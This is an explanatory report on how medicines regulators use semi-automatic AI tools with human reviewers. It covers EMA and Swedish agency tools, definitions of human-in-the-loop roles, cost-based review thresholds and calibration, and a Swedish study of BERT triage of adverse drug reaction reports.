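# Human reviewers in semi-automatic AI systems for medicines regulation

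## What medicines regulators do and where AI is used

A medicines regulator is a public authority that decides which medicines companies may sell in its territory and on what terms, and monitors those medicines for harm once patients take them. The European Union has the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national agencies that work with it, the United Kingdom has the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and the United States has the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All of them work through large amounts of text, and in recent years they have begun to use AI for some of this work. AI here means software that infers outputs such as classifications, text or recommendations from its input. Under an executive order, US federal agencies now use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI (FDA, 2026).

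Regulators usually keep a human reviewer in the process, which makes the system semi-automatic. The reviewer can have one of three jobs. A reviewer who resolves conflicts settles cases where two sources, or the software and a colleague, give different answers. A reviewer who checks compliance compares a document, or what the software found in it, with a rule. A reviewer who makes the final decision starts from a machine's score, summary or draft and is responsible for what happens next.

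### One medicine, from dossier to safety signal

A company that wants to sell a new tablet for type 2 diabetes throughout the EU first puts together a dossier of trial results, laboratory and animal data, a description of the manufacturing process, and a proposed text for the leaflet. Before the scientific work starts, the regulator's staff decide whether the dossier is fit to go forward. MHRA's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024) describes the British version of this step, in which assessors look for gaps, errors and discrepancies against criteria that depend on the type of product. A false alarm at this step delays the application and therefore patients' access to the medicine. If everyone overlooks a gap, such as missing data on patients with weak kidneys, the approved dose may be unsuitable for those patients.

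EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) then assesses the tablet's quality, safety and efficacy and recommends whether to authorise it. The European Commission grants or refuses authorisation based on the committee's report, according to *Our Involvement in the CHMP*, a page from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German vaccines regulator. Pink Sheet's *European CHMP Opinions and MAA Updates* reports that the Commission usually decides within 67 days. The authorisation covers the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, as EMA explains, but each country settles price and reimbursement for itself.

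If the assessors overlook a harm, patients take a medicine that does them more damage than good, and if they overestimate one, patients go without a treatment that would have helped. There is less room for error with medicines for very rare diseases, or for life-threatening ones that have no satisfactory treatment, because EMA can recommend approving these medicines on limited evidence if the company supplies more later.

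Assessors will also have less time. EMA (2026) welcomed the publication of new EU pharmaceutical legislation on 3 December 2026. According to HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek news report on the agency's announcement, the law shortens the scientific assessment of a new medicine from 210 to 180 days and reduces EMA's committees for human medicines from five to two. It enters into force on 23 December 2026 and applies from December 2028. EMA's *Artificial intelligence* page describes the agency's AI work as part of the preparations for the law. It is unclear whether assessors will also check the software's output less as a result of the shorter deadline.

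An authorised medicine comes with product information, the officially approved text on its use and risks, in one version for professionals and one for patients. The company drafts it, the committee agrees the wording and the Commission approves it. Doctors and patients choose treatments partly based on this text, so an error in it can affect every prescription. For example, if the advice on kidney function is missing, patients who clear the drug slowly can be given too much of it.

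In the EU, inspectors from the national agencies also visit factories and decide whether they follow good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines to a consistent standard. If they miss a contaminated production line, patients get tablets that differ from the ones the committee assessed, however good the trial data were.

Trials can be too small to reveal a medicine's rare harms, which may appear only once it is on sale. If a medicine causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). Regulators therefore collect adverse reaction reports, each describing a suspected harmful reaction in a patient. This is part of pharmacovigilance, which means collecting and assessing safety information about medicines, chiefly after they reach the market. The international exchange of adverse reaction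 reports grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the late 1950s and early 1960s. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), published by CIOMS, an international council of medical science bodies, traces the exchange to a World Health Organization programme of 1968.

Reports of suspected reactions come from many sources. The Swedish Medical Products Agency's *How to prepare the product information for submission* includes the standard wording for asking health professionals to report every suspected reaction and telling patients that they can report directly. Staff at the company or the agency then decide whether a report is serious, whether it duplicates another and how to code it. Most single mistakes at this step probably harm nobody, but filing a serious report as minor is dangerous because the report waits in the wrong queue while other patients keep taking the drug.

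A safety signal is information, often a cluster of similar reports, that points to a new risk or a change in a known one. EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) assesses the signal and may recommend no action, a new warning, a restriction or withdrawal from the market. If the EU-wide authorisation has to change, the Commission again takes the binding decision. Missing a signal leaves patients exposed to the harm, and a false signal can frighten them into stopping a medicine that was working, such as a tablet that controlled their diabetes.

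### Software that scores and software that writes

A classifier puts a case into a category. It learns from examples that people have already labelled, such as old reports marked "serious" or "not serious". It then gives each new report a score, say 0.83 for "serious", and the agency chooses the score above which a report counts as serious. *Regulatory AI and data science at the Swedish Medical Products Agency*, a conference talk by the agency's head of AI, Westman, describes PhaVAI, a classifier the agency built to grade the severity of adverse event reports.

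A large language model learns which words tend to follow which from a very large body of writing, and uses those patterns to generate text piece by piece. *AI@MPA toolbox*, a set of slides by Doyle on the Swedish agency's tools, says that developers train these models mainly to generate plausible text, not to be truthful, and that fluent false statements ("hallucinations") are common. Doyle advises treating the model as a junior colleague and choosing tasks where a text that is 90% right is a good start, rather than tasks where the other 10% could be a catastrophe.

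One partial remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a fixed collection of documents for passages close in meaning to the question, and the model then writes its answer from them. This makes the model less likely to invent information, but it does not help when the search misses the relevant passage.

Classifiers are easier to grade. Take 1,000 invented adverse reaction reports, of which 100 are truly serious:

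| | Classifier: serious | Classifier: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly serious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly not serious | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

- **Sensitivity** (also called recall) is the share of the truly serious reports that the classifier finds: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of the other reports that it correctly leaves alone: 855 of 900, or 95%.
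- **Precision** is the share of its alarms that are right: 90 of 135, or 67%.

The classifier wrongly marked ten reports in the top row "not serious", and these errors can hurt patients. The 45 false alarms take up staff time.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the serious cases are. If the same classifier processes 10,000 reports, 100 of them serious, it still finds 90 but also raises 495 false alarms, and precision drops to 15%. A reviewer would open 585 reports to find those 90. Overall accuracy is of little use here, because a program that marked every report "not serious" would be right 99% of the time.

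### What European regulators use now

The broadest overview is EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (12 May 2026), which covers human and veterinary medicines but does not claim to be complete. The European network of agencies uses AI mainly for finding information in documents ("knowledge mining"), personal productivity and automating processes. By November 2026, EMA's website also listed data analysis to inform decisions about medicines.

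Scientific Explorer, which EMA launched in March 2024, belongs to the first group. It is a search engine for the agency's scientific advice letters to companies, and now also for the public assessment reports on new medicines. EMA's Q&A, *Scientific Explorer* (2026), explains that a large language model uses a fixed list of questions to extract facts from each document for the search engine. An assessor who wants to know how colleagues dealt with a complicated trial design gets a list of documents and opens the originals. No AI-generated text enters the procedure, and EMA strongly advises users to check the source documents.

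EMA and the national agencies tested the extraction by pulling the same facts out of a set of documents by hand. They combined precision and recall into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, which EMA takes as a sign of high reliability. These are respectable scores for a search aid, but F1 doesn't show whether the errors are mostly wrong extractions or missed facts. A score of 0.89 could come from a tool that is almost never wrong in what it extracts (precision 0.98) but misses nearly one fact in five (recall 0.815), or from a tool with those two figures reversed. An assessor can catch a wrong extraction by opening the source document, but if a precedent is missing from the results, the assessor has no document to check. EMA also reworded its questions where this improved the score, and does not say whether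 it then tested the new wording on fresh documents. If it did not, the scores probably overstate the tool's performance a little.

The Swedish agency offers its own collection, the AI@MPA toolbox, to regulators across the network, and Doyle counts 24 agencies that use it. EMA speaks of six applications. Doyle's slides describe these five:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| M-RECON | Finds guidelines and approved products relevant to a dossier |
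| PICROSS | Searches product information by exact words or by meaning |
| PACKSIM | Finds medicine packages that resemble each other |
| SCHEMA | Finds known substances similar to a new molecule, as an early hint about its safety |
| REGULUS | Summarises, translates and compares documents, and answers regulatory questions |

The sixth is presumably RADAR, short for "raw data augmented review", which Westman presents alongside the agency's analyses of raw trial data.

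REGULUS is the only one of these systems intended to write text. M-RECON, for example, compares documents. It cuts two documents into overlapping chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the distance between every chunk of the first document and every chunk of the second. If one document has four chunks and the other has three, the software calculates twelve distances and averages those of the three best matches, because three is the smaller number of chunks. The guidelines with the shortest average distance to the dossier are the most likely to be relevant. In Doyle's experience, the results most help inexperienced assessors and those who work across several fields of medicine. Inexperienced assessors are presumably also the least likely to notice that a guideline is missing from the list.

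Other tools are less visible from outside. In 2025 the network adopted a catalogue so that agencies could see, share and reuse each other's tools. The uses EMA lists for it include invoicing, email distribution, meeting minutes, detecting commercially confidential passages, screening the scientific literature for adverse reactions, and pharmacovigilance triage, which means sorting safety information by urgency. The last two deserve more caution than the rest. An assessor given a bad summary can still read the document, but a report that triage software ranks last may go unread for a long time. On the veterinary side, Pinheiro and Romero list automated adjudication of adverse reactions among the agency's use cases in *Artificial intelligence at EMA*, which would bring the software even closer to making the judgement itself.

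The 61 "use cases" often mentioned alongside these tools are mostly plans. The network collected them in 2025 through workshops with the national agencies. They cover drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, information retrieval, and a mix of other tasks. For the first two areas, the agencies intend to share tested, reusable instructions for language models, so that assessors in different countries use the same wording for the same request.

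EMA's survey of the network's tools describes what the tools are for but doesn't give their error rates. EMA lists model validation, audit frameworks and continuous monitoring among the areas that still need research investment.

Companies also use AI. Some have told EMA that they use generative AI, or are exploring it, to draft submissions and answer regulators' questions, and others have discussed using AI to manage adverse reaction reports. A reviewer may therefore read an AI-generated summary of a dossier that was itself partly drafted with AI. AI can also be used to produce trial evidence. In March 2025 the CHMP issued its first favourable opinion on such a method, a tool that helps pathologists grade liver biopsies. According to EMA's *Artificial intelligence* page, a human pathologist supervises the tool.

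### Beyond the EU

The MHRA was among the first regulators to use AI in pharmacovigilance, initially as an extra quality check on reports of suspected reactions to COVID-19 vaccines. In April 2024 it set out a plan for a classifier that would give the documents in a dossier a score or a recommendation on each criterion, so that experts could spend their time judging whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The plan drew on similar approaches already deployed by organisations in Canada, Australia and Switzerland, among others.

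The FDA has given its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa, and South Africa's regulator has worked on a tool for dossiers. Members of the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities have also discussed a chatbot that handles first contact on clinical trial applications and an AI-assisted tool for assessing the quality of generic medicines, though EMA does not name the regulators behind them.

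## What counts as semi-automatic

A system is fully automatic, semi-automatic or assistive depending on what a person must do before its output takes effect. In a fully automatic system, nobody examines individual cases. In a semi-automatic system, software does part of the work, and a person must act on some or all cases before the output takes effect. An assistive system gives people information that they may use or ignore.

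EMA's Scientific Explorer is assistive, because an assessor can write a whole assessment without opening it. Software that suggests a code for each adverse reaction report is semi-automatic if a staff member has to accept or correct the code before it enters the database. If the code goes straight into the database, the software is fully automatic.

### Three levels of automation

These definitions are close to a three-level scheme in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to...* (van Kolfschooten, 2024), an article on patients' rights under EU data protection law. Its examples come from clinical medicine, not medicines regulation.

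An assisting system makes a suggestion, and the health professional chooses whether to follow it. For example, software labels a picture of a skin lesion as benign or malignant, and the doctor looks at both the picture and the label before making a diagnosis. A partially automated system makes the decision but requests human input in some cases. One such system sorts medical images into positive and negative, and shows the original image to a doctor only if the case is borderline. A fully automated system, in principle, makes decisions without human involvement. Van Kolfschooten thinks that full automation is not yet entirely possible in medicine, but that developers could achieve it with insulin pumps. The pump would learn a patient's habits from sensors, a fitness tracker and their phone's location, and would deliver insulin without the patient reporting what they had eaten. Full automation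 is much easier for a regulator's software, which mostly moves text and database entries around.

Two of her other examples of partial automation resemble assistive systems, because a person decides what to do about the patients the software picks out. In one, software searches patient records for people who could join a clinical trial, and a person makes the selection. In the other, a wearable or implanted device detects irregular heart rhythms and alerts the patient's cardiologist. But the software alone screens out everyone else, so the cardiologist gets no alert if the device wrongly classifies a rhythm as normal. To classify a system, it therefore helps to look at the cases that no person reviews.

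Van Kolfschooten's assisting level also includes some systems that are semi-automatic by the definition above. The skin software is assistive if the doctor is free to ignore it, but semi-automatic if the clinic requires the doctor to confirm or reject its label before filing a diagnosis, even though the doctor still looks at every picture.

### Automating some steps and not others

The label "semi-automatic" can hide large differences between the steps of a system. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and argued that designers can automate each of these to a different degree.

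The search for duplicate reports is a good example. A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, and if the agency counts it twice, a harmless medicine can look dangerous. Software can look for such pairs and either show them to a reviewer or delete the extra report itself:

| Step | Scientific Explorer | Duplicate search with a reviewer | Automatic removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
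| Gathering | Software finds documents | Software collects similar reports | Software collects similar reports |
| Analysing | Assessor reads the originals | Software scores each pair | Software scores each pair |
| Deciding | Assessor | Reviewer | Software applies a cut-off |
| Acting | Assessor | Reviewer | Software removes a report |

The two duplicate searches can use the same software for gathering and analysing, but CIOMS points out that an organisation may want to set it differently for each. If a person will review every suspected pair, the software can flag less certain matches too, but it should be more conservative if it removes duplicates by itself before the statistical search for signals. An agency might show a reviewer every pair with a similarity score above 0.6 but allow automatic removal only above 0.95 (both numbers are invented). Two reports may look like duplicates because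 two women of the same age had liver failure on the same drug in the same month. A reviewer can notice that they are different people, whereas automatic removal deletes one of the cases and weakens a true signal.

CIOMS describes the division of work between people and AI as a continuum. At one end, the software only prepares material, and a person assesses it and decides. At the other, the system is almost fully automated and a person only checks quality. Systems in between pass difficult cases to a specialist, as with van Kolfschooten's borderline images.

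### In the loop, on the loop and in command

Another common way to describe the person's role is by their position relative to a "loop", meaning one round of the system's work from input to decision. In chapter 4 of its report, CIOMS takes three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI:

- With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
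- With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. The system has more autonomy.
- With a human in command, a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. This includes deciding not to use it, or making sure that people can override it.

These three roles will often belong to different people. Suppose an agency uses a classifier to grade the severity of adverse reaction reports. The assessor who confirms or changes each grade is in the loop. The analyst who checks the classifier's error rate every month is on the loop. The director who decides that the agency won't use it for reports about children is in command. One person can have several of these roles over time. CIOMS counts experts who help build the reference data as on the loop,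 and the same experts may later be in the loop when they work with the finished system.

CIOMS warns that different sources draw the boundaries between these terms differently, and its own report contains two sets of definitions. In the executive summary, "human-in-the-loop" means that the decision results from an interaction between human and machine, while "human-on-the-loop" means that the machine makes a decision autonomously, or otherwise returns a result, and a human checks it. Chapter 4 gives the Commission's definitions. Both sets appear in the draft that CIOMS published for comment in May 2025 and in the final version later that year.

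The difference matters most for the most common arrangement, in which a person checks every output before it takes effect. This person is in the loop under chapter 4's definition, since they can intervene in every cycle, but seems to be on the loop under the executive summary's, since they check a result that the machine has returned. Suppose a company tells an inspector that its software codes 10,000 adverse reaction reports a year "with a human on the loop". An inspector who has read the summary could reasonably expect that someone checked all 10,000 codes. Under chapter 4's definition, someone need only have monitored the error statistics, perhaps without opening most of the reports.

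The chapter 4 definitions fit the rest of the report better. For example, if a classifier fails to recognise serious reports, CIOMS suggests more human-in-the-loop review, in which staff check every case the classifier has marked as non-serious until they understand the problem and deal with it. The summary calls this kind of checking of a machine's results "on the loop". A company can avoid the confusion by stating how many cases a person examines, and whether this happens before or after the output takes effect.

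Even the chapter 4 definition of "in the loop" has a weakness. It is based on what a person *can* do, so an assessor who could open every report but never does arguably meets it.

### Who holds the decision

Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that people use "human in the loop" for two different kinds of system, which differ in who controls the decision. The paper is conceptual and doesn't report an experiment.

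Natarajan and colleagues reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people supply labels, corrections or advice. On a video service, for example, a person can report that a recommendation was inappropriate, but the software treats the report as one more input and chooses the next video itself. They call a system "AI in the loop" if a person decides and the software helps. Their example is a doctor who prescribes steroid tablets for a knee injury. The software suggests that she reconsider because the patient has diabetes. She can keep the prescription because the patient is in acute pain, or change it because the patient hadn't told her about the diabetes. She could also do her job without the software.

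If an assessor has full control over the final grade of every report, CIOMS would call the arrangement "human in the loop", but Natarajan and colleagues would call it "AI in the loop".

The distinction is still useful, partly because it affects how an agency should test a system. If the software decides, its precision and recall are the natural measures. If a person decides, these numbers are not enough, because the person may misunderstand a correct output or trust a wrong one. The agency then needs to know how well the person does with the software, and whether that is better than without it.

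It is harder to say who makes the decision in practice. Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection as a task to automate, with software flagging suspicious transactions and people confirming them. But if nothing happens to a flagged transaction until someone confirms it, a person seems to make that decision, while the software decides about all the transactions it didn't flag. Natarajan and colleagues partly deal with this by describing the two kinds of system as nested. For instance, identifying drug interactions is understood well enough to automate, but it is only one part of medical diagnosis, which isn't understood well enough to automate.

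Decisions in medicines regulation are nested in the same way. The European Commission formally decides whether the diabetes tablet may stay on the market, so at that level a human institution always holds the decision. But before that, software may have selected which reports an assessor read or which earlier cases came up in a search. It makes more sense to ask who holds each smaller decision. One practical test is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. The reviewer holds the decision if the case waits, and the software holds it if the output takes effect anyway.

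### Four hard cases

**Software that only sets the reading order** is close to assistive if assessors read every report in good time, because it can delay a serious report but can't keep it from being read. This is no longer true if more reports arrive than the staff can read. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week, the staff can read 900, and the software always puts the least urgent ones last. After ten weeks 1,000 reports are unread, and new ones keep going ahead of them. The ranking has become a decision not to read these reports, made without anyone looking at them individually. This part of the system is fully automatic, although the agency can truthfully state that its software doesn't assess anything. The same software can therefore change from assistive to partly automatic when the workload rises.

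**Software whose outputs a person checks in a 5% sample.** Whether this is semi-automatic depends on how the agency chooses the sample. If the sample consists of the cases the software is least certain about, and these wait for a reviewer, the system is semi-automatic in the same way as the borderline images. If the sample is random, the other 95% of cases take effect unseen, whether or not they are doubtful. Out of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, a random 5% sample contains about five of the errors, so about 95 go through even if the reviewer is perfect. A random sample is good for estimating the error rate but does little to protect the individual patient. It is more accurate to call this system fully automatic with a human on the loop, although one could argue that it is semi-automatic because a person acts on *some* cases.

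A semi-automatic system can become almost fully automatic as human review decreases, even if the software stays the same. CIOMS accepts that an organisation may start with a high share of human review and gradually reduce the number or depth of the checks as its confidence grows.

**Software that closes a case unless someone objects.** Suppose the software marks a report as needing no follow-up and closes it after five working days unless an assessor stops it with one click. The software makes the decision, because the cases close even if the assessor is ill for a week. Any case that closes without anyone opening it has gone through a fully automatic system, even though the assessor can intervene in every cycle and therefore counts as a human in the loop by the wording of chapter 4. The agency could make the system semi-automatic by keeping each case open until someone confirms that it can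 be closed. This would take more staff time, and unconfirmed cases would build up while the assessor was ill, but the agency would see the backlog.

A system that can't act without a reviewer's signature is semi-automatic on paper. The reviewer also holds the decision, in the sense that nothing happens if they do nothing. But if the reviewer signs without ever looking at the case, the system is fully automatic in practice, although the signature still identifies someone who is responsible.

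Signing without reading is hard to detect because the records of a careless reviewer and a careful one can look identical. Timing gives some indication, since a reviewer who signs 400 case summaries in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each. That may be enough to check a code but not to compare a summary with a long medical record. The agency could also record whether the reviewer opened the source document. Whether the reviewer read the case may also matter legally, since Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Signing without reading differs from automation bias, in which a reviewer may examine the case and still accept a wrong output despite evidence against it.

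### What reaches the reviewer

A reviewer who resolves conflicts, checks compliance or makes the final decision is in the loop for the cases that reach them, but can miss errors that the process never shows them. For example, the dossier for the diabetes tablet might have no data on patients with weak kidneys. If the software and a colleague both miss the gap, their results match, so the reviewer who resolves conflicts never hears about it. If the software wrongly marks the kidney data as present, a compliance reviewer who only looks at items marked "missing" won't find the gap. If an AI-written summary doesn't mention kidneys, the person who makes the final decision may not think to look for the data.

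Each reviewer could find the gap by reading the whole dossier, but then the software would save little time. The table describes the usual arrangement, in which the reviewer relies at least partly on the earlier steps.

| Job | What the person sees | When they act | Errors that never reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving conflicts | Two different answers, ideally with the source document | After a disagreement comes to light and before anyone records a result | Cases in which both answers are wrong in the same way |
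| Checking compliance | A document, or the software's findings about it, next to a rule | After the software has searched or compared the text and before the document moves on | Breaches that the software missed, if the person sees only its findings, and problems that no rule covers |
| Making the final decision | A score, summary or draft, with the source material if they open it | At the end, before the output takes effect | Facts missing from the summary, and cases or documents that an earlier step filtered out |

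## How to choose between full and partial automation

The software saves little staff time if a person reviews every case, but without any review, all of its errors take effect. An agency can automate partially by having a person review only the cases where preventing the likely errors is worth the staff time.

### The review threshold

Suppose a classifier has marked an adverse reaction report "not serious". The choice depends on four quantities:

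- **e** is the probability that the machine is wrong about this report.
- **h** is the probability that the result is still wrong after a person has reviewed it, which depends on how well reviewers catch the machine's errors.
- **C** is the cost of an error.
- **R** is the cost of a review.

Filing the report without review has an expected cost of e × C. Reviewing it costs R, plus h × C for the errors that remain. Review therefore pays when

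(e − h) × C > R, or equivalently e > h + R ÷ C.

The right-hand side of the second formula is the review threshold. In an invented example, a review takes 10 minutes, an error is as bad as losing 500 minutes, and 1% of results are still wrong after review. The threshold is then 1% + 10 ÷ 500 = 3%. If a report has a 5% chance of error, the average loss is equivalent to 25 minutes without review and 15 with it. At a 2% chance of error, the average loss is 10 minutes without review and 15 with it.

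C is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because it expresses harm to patients in minutes of staff time. An agency can try a range of values instead of defending a single one. If C is between 250 and 1,000 minutes, the threshold is between 5% and 2%, so the exact value of C affects the choice only for reports whose chance of error is within that range.

The threshold also depends on how h varies with e. If reviewers leave 1% of results wrong however easy the case, the threshold can't fall below 1%, even for a catastrophic error, because below that point the reviewer is less reliable than the machine. If reviewers instead catch two-thirds of the machine's errors and add none of their own, review is worthwhile when ⅔ × e × C > R. This again gives a threshold of 3% in the example, but the threshold falls towards zero as C grows. The first assumption can justify leaving some cases to the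 machine however high C is, while the second requires a person to review everything once C is high enough. An agency for which errors are very costly needs to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

Engineers first developed rules of this kind for machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, correct readings and "rejections", in which the machine declines to identify a character. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to a later paper by Chow (1970). Under Chow's reject rule, the machine rejects a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the fixed cost of a rejection. The review threshold is the same rule, with R + h × C (15 minutes in the example) as the cost of a rejection.

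### When one kind of error costs more

So far the example has covered only missed serious reports. A false alarm costs much less, say 20 minutes of an assessor's time on a report that turns out to be minor. If p is the probability that a report is serious, the agency has three options:

| Option | Expected cost in minutes | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| File as not serious, without review | 500 × p | below 3% |
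| Send to a reviewer | 10 + 1% × 500 = 15 | between 3% and 25% |
| File as serious, without review | 20 × (1 − p) | above 25% |

(The middle row counts every error that remains after review as a missed serious report.)

The cases around 50%, where the classifier is least certain, are therefore not the ones worth reviewing. A report with a 40% chance of being serious is probably minor, but the expected loss is smaller if it goes straight into the urgent queue than if someone checks the label first. An agency that sends only scores between 40% and 60% to a reviewer would file as minor a report with a 30% chance of being serious, at an expected loss of 150 minutes.

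### Calibration

To use the threshold, the agency has to know e for each report. A classifier's score may not be an accurate probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual share of serious reports, so that about 2 in every 100 reports with a score of 2% are serious. To check this, the agency needs reports that are already known to be serious or not and that the developers didn't use for training. It groups these reports by score and checks whether the share of serious reports in each group matches the scores.

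Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 reports a 2% chance of being serious. With a threshold of 3%, the agency files them all as minor without review. If the check shows that 60 of them are serious instead of the predicted 20, the true probability is 6%. Filing them without review then loses an average of 30 minutes per report, whereas a review would have taken 15, so the agency loses a net 250 hours.

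*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports better results with this method on remote-sensing images. For adverse reaction reports, this would mean one threshold for those marked "serious" and another for those marked "not serious". The agency can also correct the scores, for example by treating every 2% as 6%, but the correction only works while new reports resemble those in the check.

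Calibration alone isn't enough for choosing which reports to review. If a third of all reports are serious, a classifier that gives every report a score of one third is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the serious reports from the rest.

### How much to automate

A useful classifier also separates the safe cases from the doubtful ones. An agency can check how well it does this by ranking the cases from most to least certain, automating them in that order, and plotting the error rate among the automated cases against the share automated.

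In this invented example, a calibrated classifier has divided 10,000 reports into four groups. It misclassifies 0.5% of the first 6,000 reports, 2% of the next 2,000, 8% of the next 1,000 and 25% of the last 1,000. As before, each error counts as 500 minutes of lost time, and the other numbers are unchanged.

| Share automated | Error rate among automated reports | Errors left, including after review | Total cost in hours |
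|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | 2,500 |
| 60% | 0.5% | 70 | 1,250 |
| 80% | 0.9% | 90 | 1,083 |
| 90% | 1.7% | 160 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 4.0% | 400 | 3,333 |

The first two columns give the curve, which rises slowly at first and steeply at the end because the hardest reports come last. Automating 80% costs the least. The 3% threshold leads to the same choice, since under it the groups with 8% and 25% errors go to a reviewer.

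Partial automation is only worthwhile if the classifier's scores show which of its outputs are doubtful. If the classifier were equally uncertain about every report, with a 4% chance of error for each, its overall error rate would be the same, but every report would be above the threshold and the agency would have to review all 10,000.

The table also shows fewer errors with 60% automation than with full review. This follows from the assumption that reviewers get 1% of even the easiest cases wrong. If their error rate on easy cases is lower, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

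An agency may not have enough staff to follow the threshold. If it can review only 1,000 of these reports, it has to automate 90%, and the total time rises by 417 hours. Reviewing the other 1,000 doubtful reports would take 167 hours of staff time and prevent 70 errors, so the agency has a reason to hire another reviewer.

### The Swedish triage study

A study from the Swedish Medical Products Agency shows how much a real classifier's results can differ from these tidy numbers. Assessors there handle reports in order of priority, so a report of a serious reaction can wait too long if the sender didn't label it as serious. In *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023) tested whether software could recognise serious reports from their wording. A reaction counts as serious if, for example, it leads to death, a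 stay in hospital, permanent disability or a birth defect.

The team trained and tuned four models on 14,985 reports from 2017 to 2020, of which 5,557 were serious. The team gave the models only the free text and the reaction terms, not separate data on the patient or the medicine. To protect privacy, the team removed all digits from the free text, which presumably also removed doses and laboratory values.

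Two of the models used BERT, a type of language model that represents text as numbers for tasks such as classification. The Swedish version had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team trained it further on nearly 90,000 older reports, but this barely improved the results. Privacy rules prevented the team from sending reports to outside servers, so they didn't test larger models such as GPT-4. The results are therefore dated and don't show what current models can do.

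Once the models were final, the team tested them on 3,443 reports from the first half of 2021. This was a prospective test, meaning that the reports were newer than anything the developers had used:

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with decision trees | 54.2% | 91.2% |
| LSTM, a neural network trained from scratch | 57.8% | 89.7% |
| BERT with decision trees | 62.2% | 91.3% |
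| BERT trained to classify | 65.8% | 91.3% |

If the best model had set the priority of each report by itself, it would have put about 400 of the 1,170 serious reports in the slow queue (1,170 × 0.342). It would also have wrongly marked about 198 of the 2,273 other reports as urgent (2,273 × 0.087).

The model would thus have marked 2,475 reports "not serious", but the agency's database listed about 16% of them as serious. With the invented costs above, review is worthwhile at a 3% chance of error, so the agency couldn't have left the whole group to the software. It could have automated only part of the group, and only if the scores reliably identified reports with a much lower chance of error.

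The BERT models may have been poorly suited to choosing which cases to review. Bergman and colleagues found that they gave more extreme scores than the two simpler models, even when they were wrong. The simpler models made more errors overall, but fewer of their scores were completely wrong. So the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best one for this task. The agency would have to check each model's calibration to find out which is.

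Bergman and colleagues wanted the software to find reports that assessors were likely to upgrade, so that a person could look at these earlier. They wrote that every case still needed a human in the loop. An agency could also treat a report as urgent if either the sender or the software marks it as serious. The software could then raise a report's priority but never lower it. The software's overall sensitivity doesn't show how much this would help, because it combines serious reports that the senders had already labelled correctly with those they hadn't.

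#### Comparison with two assessors

The team also gave 200 separate reports, 93 of them serious, to two experienced assessors. The assessors saw the same text as the software and didn't know the labels in the database.

| | Accuracy | Serious reports missed (of 93) | False alarms (of 107) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 78.0% | 21 | 23 |
| Assessor 2 | 80.0% | 24 | 16 |
| Best BERT model | 78.5% | 32 | 11 |

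The assessors found 77% and 74% of the serious reports, and the model found 66%. Bergman and colleagues describe the model's performance as close to the human level, which is fair for accuracy, because fewer false alarms made up for the additional serious reports it missed. But if a missed report takes up 500 minutes and a false alarm 20, the model's errors take up 32% more time than the second assessor's and 48% more than the first's.

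This comparison is uncertain, partly because it uses only 93 serious reports, which gives each sensitivity a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The agency could also lower the score at which the model marks a report as serious, which would find more serious reports but raise more false alarms. The assessors' results don't give h for normal work, when assessors can see the rest of the report and sometimes ask for more information.

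#### Errors in the labels

Some of the model's apparent misses may be correct classifications. If the sender marks a report as serious, the agency never downgrades it, even if an assessor finds nothing serious in it, though assessors do upgrade reports. The database therefore contains some "serious" reports whose text describes nothing serious, and the study counts the software as wrong when it classifies them as non-serious. In several cases, the models and both assessors agreed on a classification that differed from the one in the database.

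The study doesn't give the number of wrong labels. If 100 of the 400 missed reports were in fact minor, the model's sensitivity would rise from 66% to 72%, but about 12% of the reports it marked "not serious" would still be serious, four times the 3% threshold. Wrong labels also affect what the software learns in training.

### Rare errors with catastrophic costs

Average accuracy counts all errors equally. For example, two programs might each process 10,000 reports. The first makes 100 errors that each lose 20 minutes, or 2,000 minutes in total. The second makes only 20 errors, but one of them hides an early report of fatal liver failure and delays a warning, which loses 100,000 minutes. The second program is more accurate (99.8% against 99%), but its errors lose about 50 times as much time.

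A test may not reveal such an error. If the error occurs once in 10,000 reports, a test on 3,443 reports, the size of the Swedish test, has a 29% chance of including at least one case. If the test finds none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,150. The agency would need about 30,000 reports without such an error to be reasonably confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

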